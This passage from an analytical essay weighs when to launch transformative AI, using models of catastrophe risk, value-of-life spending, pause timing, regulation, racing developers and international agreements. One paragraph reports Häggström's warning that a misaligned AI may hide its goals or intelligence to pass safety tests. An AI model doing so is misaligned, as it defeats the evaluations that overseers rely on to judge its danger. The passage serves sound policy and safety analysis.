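The argument depends on governments responding reasonably well to the danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures can reverse the result. It also depends on safety measures improving fast enough to match dangerous technology. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. Speeding up raises the total risk from finite to infinite, which makes a catastrophe certain.

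The danger may also come from introducing a technology rather than from living with it. If each experiment carries the same risk no matter when it is done, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but if rushing makes each one more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. Launching transformative AI is like an experiment that preparation makes safer, so the case for faster growth in general doesn't directly apply to it.

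In the shared case, faster progress helps only if it includes safety research. Launching in year 19 instead of year 38 without speeding up safety work lowers humanity's chance of survival from about 95% to 91%. If safety work advances twice as fast, the best launch date is year 22 and the chance of survival rises to 97%.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. This is a good argument against halting all technological progress for the sake of survival, but a much weaker one against delaying one dangerous technology while medicine, safety research and the rest of the economy continue to advance.

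### The value of a statistical life

When governments set safety rules, they regularly compare money with risks of death by asking how much people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of a particular person's life, and few people could pay that much to avoid certain death.

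*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much the United States should spend on making AI safer. American agencies set this value at about $10 million or more. At $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this response was ideal.

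How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output on safety would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people now alive. The share rises to 29.5% if future generations together get as much weight as one more population of today's size, with twice as much life ahead of each person.

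Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, no spending would be justified in the main case. Large budgets can be sensible under many assumptions, but the average depends on guesses about how effective the spending is.

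Age matters because it affects how many years a person has left. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. At 50, the same person has 30 years left, worth $7.5 million. The same yearly rate gives the following values for the people in the earlier examples.

| Person | Average years left | Value of remaining life | Value of removing a 1% risk of death |
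|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 25 | 52.1 | $13.0 million | $130,000 |
| Person of 40, in Jones's example | 40 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| Person of 55 | 27.7 | $6.9 million | $69,000 |
| Man of 80 | 8.5 | $2.1 million | $21,000 |

Under this method, a society with more old people should spend less on preventing extinction. A planner could instead value every life equally and treat a death at 80 as being as serious as a death at 25. The fair-innings argument and other prioritarian weights give still other answers, and market data on what people pay for safety can't show which approach is right.

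If a successful launch would give everyone the same very long life, people of different ages would lose almost the same amount from extra risk at launch. If success brings 1,400 years, a man of 80 and a man of 25 who both live to see the launch would each lose 14 expected years from one percentage point of extra risk. Waiting would still affect them differently. If a launch were sure to succeed, the older man would lose about 78 expected years by waiting one year, because he has a 5.6% chance of dying first, while the younger man would lose about two. Ordinary values of a statistical life don't reflect such long lives, because they come from people who expect a normal lifespan. Jones allows for some benefits from AI by letting the value of a life rise to $15 million in his simulations, far less than the $350 million that 1,400 years would be worth at $250,000 each.

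Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a related argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* As Jones describes it, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk without giving any weight to future generations. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so lowering the chance that they all die by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion. A government that already uses this value for road safety or clean air could justify spending far more on AI safety by the same reasoning, if it had evidence that the money would lower the risk.

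Spending is also less divisive than delay, because it can make every launch date safer. Suppose it halved the probability of catastrophe at each date in the shared case. The average person's preferred delay would fall from 9.4 years to 2.8, and their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch would rise from 64% to 76%. Humanity's preferred delay would fall from 38 years to 31, and its chance of survival would rise slightly. Their preferred dates would still be almost three decades apart, but both would be better off.

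## Judging a delay of one or two years

The dates that suit a person, a population and humanity can be decades apart, but the debate in 2026 is about a much shorter delay. In September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan describes it, he argues that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could allow a year or two for testing and for research into how AI systems work and how to align them.

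Gan lists four of the more specific measures that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had proposed in August. The first is a temporary pause in improving the most capable systems. The second reserves computing power for customers (70% in the group's example) and published safety research (25%). The third requires companies to use nine-month-old models for AI research. The fourth caps the existential risk that each company may run, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. The group estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped, which limits how long they can wait.

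### The test for a short delay

Nobody has to calculate the best launch date to judge a delay of one year. Let p be the catastrophe probability for a launch now, G the amount by which a year's delay would lower it, and m the assessor's yearly hazard. If the prize is very large, only the chance of reaching it matters. A launch now gives a chance of 1 − p, and a launch in a year gives (1 − m) × (1 − p + G). Waiting is better when

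G > (1 − p) × m/(1 − m)

For small hazards, the right side is close to (1 − p) × m. The factor 1 − p is there because some of the people who die during the wait, one in five at a 20% risk, would have died in the launch anyway.

The table applies the simpler form of the test at p = 20%, where a launch now gives everyone an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The last column assumes that a year's delay lowers the catastrophe probability by two points, to 18%, the same proportional fall as in the shared case.

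| Assessor | Yearly hazard | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay | Chance of reaching the prize after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society facing a 0.1% extinction hazard | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 81.9% |
| Man of 25 | 0.16% | 0.13 points | 81.9% |
| Everyone alive | 0.76% | 0.6 points | 81.4% |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 2.0 points | 80.0% |
| Man of 80 | 5.6% | 4.5 points | 77.4% |

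A two-point gain more than makes up for the delay for the society, the young man and the living population. Bostrom's average person breaks even, and the man of 80 loses by waiting. At American death rates, a man gains from this delay if he is younger than about 71.

The gain is large for everyone alive taken together. About 62 million people would die of ordinary causes during the year, and about 50 million of them would have survived if the launch had come at the start of it. The lower risk would save about 163 million people on average, so the delay would save a net 113 million.

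The present death rate is the right one for a one-year decision because people hardly age in a year. Bostrom's hazard of 2.5% is more than three times that rate, which makes the delay look like a closer call than it is. For a two-year delay to benefit the population, the risk of AI catastrophe must fall by a total of about 1.2 percentage points.

Impatience can raise the threshold. If people discount the future at 3% a year and expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the fall needed to justify a delay for the living population rises from 0.6 to about 1.5 points a year. If they expect life to be no better, any fall is enough.

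The fall in risk needed to justify a one-year delay also depends on the starting risk. At a 75% risk, the man of 80 needs a fall of only 1.4 percentage points, because he would probably not survive an immediate launch. At a 5% risk, he needs a fall of 5.3 points, which is more than the entire risk, so waiting a year would not be worthwhile for him even if it made the launch perfectly safe.

### Why the date of a pause matters

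A year of waiting may remove much more risk at one stage than at another. Bostrom divides the time before a launch into two phases. In Phase 1, no system capable of transforming the world exists, so safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and theory. Phase 2 begins when developers could launch such a system but choose to wait. Researchers can then examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work.

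He expects a burst of rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress. Once researchers have solved the easier problems, he expects progress to return to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years, until only slow fundamental research remains.

Invented rates can illustrate how this affects the length of a pause. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% when the system first becomes available.

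| Time since the system became available | Yearly fall in the catastrophe probability | Risk at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 70% | 14.8% |
| Next year | 30% | 10.4% |
| Next 5 years | 10% | 6.1% |
| Later | 2% | – |

A one-year pause that starts when the system becomes available lowers the risk by 8.7 percentage points. At the Phase 1 rate of 10% a year, the same pause would lower it by only two points. Even the man of 80 would accept the later pause, although he would prefer a shorter one.

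| Assessor | Preferred pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 80 | 5 months | 14% |
| Bostrom's average person | 15 months | 10% |
| Everyone alive | 4 years | 8% |
| Man of 25 | 6 years | 6% |
| Society facing a 0.1% extinction hazard | 19 years | 5% |

The assessors still disagree about how long to wait, but all of them now want to wait at least a few months. In Bostrom's own calculations, which include discounting, a better life after the launch and some risk aversion, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. It is only modestly shorter if ordinary mortality doubles during the pause.

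He also finds that, in many of his scenarios, developers should hurry through Phase 1 to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. In one result, developers should launch a system after 1.3 years, including the pause, when by default it would become available in five years. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

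The advice is risky if developers hurry but then fail to pause. Suppose that the system in the example is five years away by default and that safety work during those five years lowers the risk from 34% to 20%. With the default schedule and a 15-month pause, Bostrom's average person has a 77% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. If developers produced the system at once and still paused for 15 months, the chance would be 80%. Without the pause, it would be 66%. Hurrying could therefore gain three percentage points or lose about 11. If the pause were certain on the slower schedule, hurrying would improve this person's chance only if developers were more than about 76% likely to pause afterwards.

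In this example, the living population as a whole would gain nothing from rushing, even with a guaranteed pause. Its death rate is low enough that it would want to use the slower years of safety work anyway, whether they came before or after the system existed. "Swift to harbor" therefore depends partly on the high mortality in Bostrom's model.

### Testing before launch

Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models a decision-maker who does not know the catastrophe probability when the system becomes available, and who considers 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, for an average of 50%. Safety work lowers the risk as before. Each time it removes another 20% of the remaining risk, the developers test the system, which fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk.

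By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability using new evidence, then gives an average of about 24% if the system passes and 64% if it fails. The decision-maker should respond differently to the two results, so the best policy is to decide when to launch based on the results so far, which works better than any fixed date. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, this policy leads to a short delay on average, and to a longer one if the system is very dangerous.

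These tests identify terrible systems much better than moderately dangerous ones. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80%. If the risks stayed at those levels, the system would have to pass about 20 tests in a row before the results favoured the lower risk by ten to one. For most of the assessors here, the difference between 10% and 20% would justify years of delay.

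The tests also work only if a dangerous system does not learn to pass them. Häggström warns that a misaligned AI may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or intelligence. He says growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, suggests that this awareness is emerging in current systems. If a dangerous system passed nearly every test, a pass would be almost no evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

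### When nobody knows how well safety research works

The short-delay test requires a value for G, which no one has measured. Gan examines what regulators can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. He models a laboratory's progress from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project.

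The group also judges that a system of outside risk assessments and a government cap could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan represents this as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% over a year. This is far more than the 10% a year in the shared case, and it comes from a judgment about policy rather than a measurement of research.

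On these figures, a year's pause gains 35 points, many times what even the man of 80 needs. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give much lower median risks, of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 5% and research were equally productive, the same pause would gain about three points. That would be enough for everyone alive taken together and for Bostrom's average person, but not for the man of 80.

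Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly danger and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. The cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the danger from the final system would be about 57 times the combined cap, so research would have to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Under the delay limit, development can take at most 30 months in total. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

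One plan can keep both if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. For the first year, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety. Its total computing power quadruples in the meantime, so it can then develop the AI at the original pace with only an eighth of the total and use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers go without service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, a version with only 7.5 months of initial safety work also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of that value.

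In this model, it is usually best to pause at the beginning, because safety knowledge gained early protects every later system. This holds even if research productivity triples as AI improves. Pausing later is noticeably better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for the final systems. The best pause then begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%. This qualifies Bostrom's advice, which depends on research on the finished system being much more valuable than earlier work.

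If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make matters worse, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems. In that case, one of Gan's rules limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### How a pause could fail

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, development could move to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states or secret programmes. An exemption for national security could move it from companies to the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses.

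Other failures are political. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If people ignore warnings and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warnings could lose credibility. Regulation could add paperwork without lowering the danger, a recession could make countries more hostile to one another, and strict enforcement could lead towards totalitarian control.

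Bostrom also worries that computing power and better algorithms could accumulate during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Gan finds that this burst of progress can instead make catastrophe less likely. In the model, an early 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the laboratory later spends less time with each dangerous system. The result holds only if doubling the speed of progress no more than doubles the danger per month from new advances. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, Bostrom's worry is justified.

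The short-delay test can account for a pause that might fail by using the average change in risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and a one-year pause either lowers it by two percentage points or backfires and raises it by two. The pause benefits everyone alive only if its chance of working is above about 65%. The chance needs to be only 52% for the society facing a 0.1% extinction hazard, but 100% for Bostrom's average person.

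A small chance that the pause becomes permanent matters even more. If a two-year pause would lower the risk from 20% to 16%, a 3.3% chance that the launch never happens would cancel the benefit for everyone alive. For the society that counts future generations, a 4.6% chance would cancel it, assuming a future without transformative AI is worth very little compared with one after a successful launch.

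The chance of failure depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends when a competitor catches up and needs no new regulator. But he puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to outlive its purpose. A worldwide ban is even more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. He thinks a more limited agreement is possible, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

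### Häggström's criticism

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Häggström rejects this defence because he thinks it lets Bostrom make a reckless case for speed and then, when challenged, describe it as a mere calculation of what one moral view implies. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing that calculation first and leaving the interests of future generations for later work, which may come too late. He also fears that policymakers will take the paper literally.

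The criticism is partly fair because Bostrom does offer practical advice in "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the "swift" part comes from an analysis that gives future people no weight. But Häggström's title, *Full speed ahead!*, leaves out the "slow" part. The short-delay test also shows that counting only living people does not by itself justify haste. If the risk is 20%, the living population should accept a year's delay that lowers it by more than 0.6 percentage points.

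His other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence. He considers it paternalistic to impose such a gamble on people because their "true" preferences supposedly favour it.

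Comparing expected life-years does not resolve this objection, because a gamble can raise everyone's expected lifespan even if most people would refuse it. However, a delay also imposes deaths on people who have not agreed to it, and under majority rule, people likely to survive the delay could outvote the old and the sick. Someone who sees a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them will find these deaths less troubling than a launch without consent.

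### Who decides, and when

A short delay can become a long one if new people take over the decision each time. Suppose a committee of 50-year-old men in the shared case serves only its own interests. If the same men stay in charge, they launch after about 14 years, because their mortality rises as they age. If new 50-year-old men keep replacing them, the launch comes after about 23 years. Steady safety progress eventually ends the postponements, but someone who supported the first delay expecting a launch in year 14 would have reason to feel deceived.

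A rule fixed in advance could prevent this, but it would not adjust to what people learn in the meantime. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a rule that can change with the evidence. In their model, a regulator does not know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful, but learns more as its use expands and as time passes. A company may know more than the regulator and be more willing to take risks, since it does not bear all of the harm. The regulator caps how far the company can expand the technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives.

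They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however much it favours risk, within the limits of the model. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows, it does so for reasons that also benefit the regulator, such as private evidence of danger. Among rules with this guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon later, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. But the proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so it doesn't cover the case where new officials are more willing to wait.

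Competition creates the opposite problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, while a catastrophe would harm both. In a simplified example, either developer's launch has a 20% chance of catastrophe, success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each. A developer that launches first can expect 80 − 200, or −120. If its rival launches first, it can expect −200. Launching first is better by 80 however bad a catastrophe would be, because a catastrophe would harm the developer equally whoever launched.

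Both developers would prefer that nobody launched, which would give each a payoff of zero. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their choices, but only because each expects the other to launch. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that stable cooperation is possible before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Once the race is under way, the developers in Tan's model launch earlier than a social planner would choose. They do so because they fear losing, whereas Binder's self-interested actors launch early because they face dangers of their own while they wait.

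Tan proposes making developers share the prize, which reduces the reward for being first, or pay for the harm they cause to everyone. Liability is harder to rely on, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Tan replies that developers cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the threat of damages for a survivable one would also discourage launches that might kill everyone. The threat works only if developers think a survivable failure is reasonably likely and have enough money to pay for it.

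Rival governments could instead agree to pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it has less to copy as the gap closes. During a joint pause, both countries keep adding computing power, so either could advance more quickly if it cheated. After two years of a joint pause, a follower that cheated would need less than six months to catch up, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

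In Gan's example, an agreement can deter cheating at an acceptable cost for 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if both sides do matching safety research that each can verify, and to 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, cooperation cannot be sustained even at the start. These figures depend on assumptions about each country's interests, and a race remains possible in every case. On these assumptions, a one-year joint pause is feasible, but a two-year pause needs verified safety research or cheaper monitoring.
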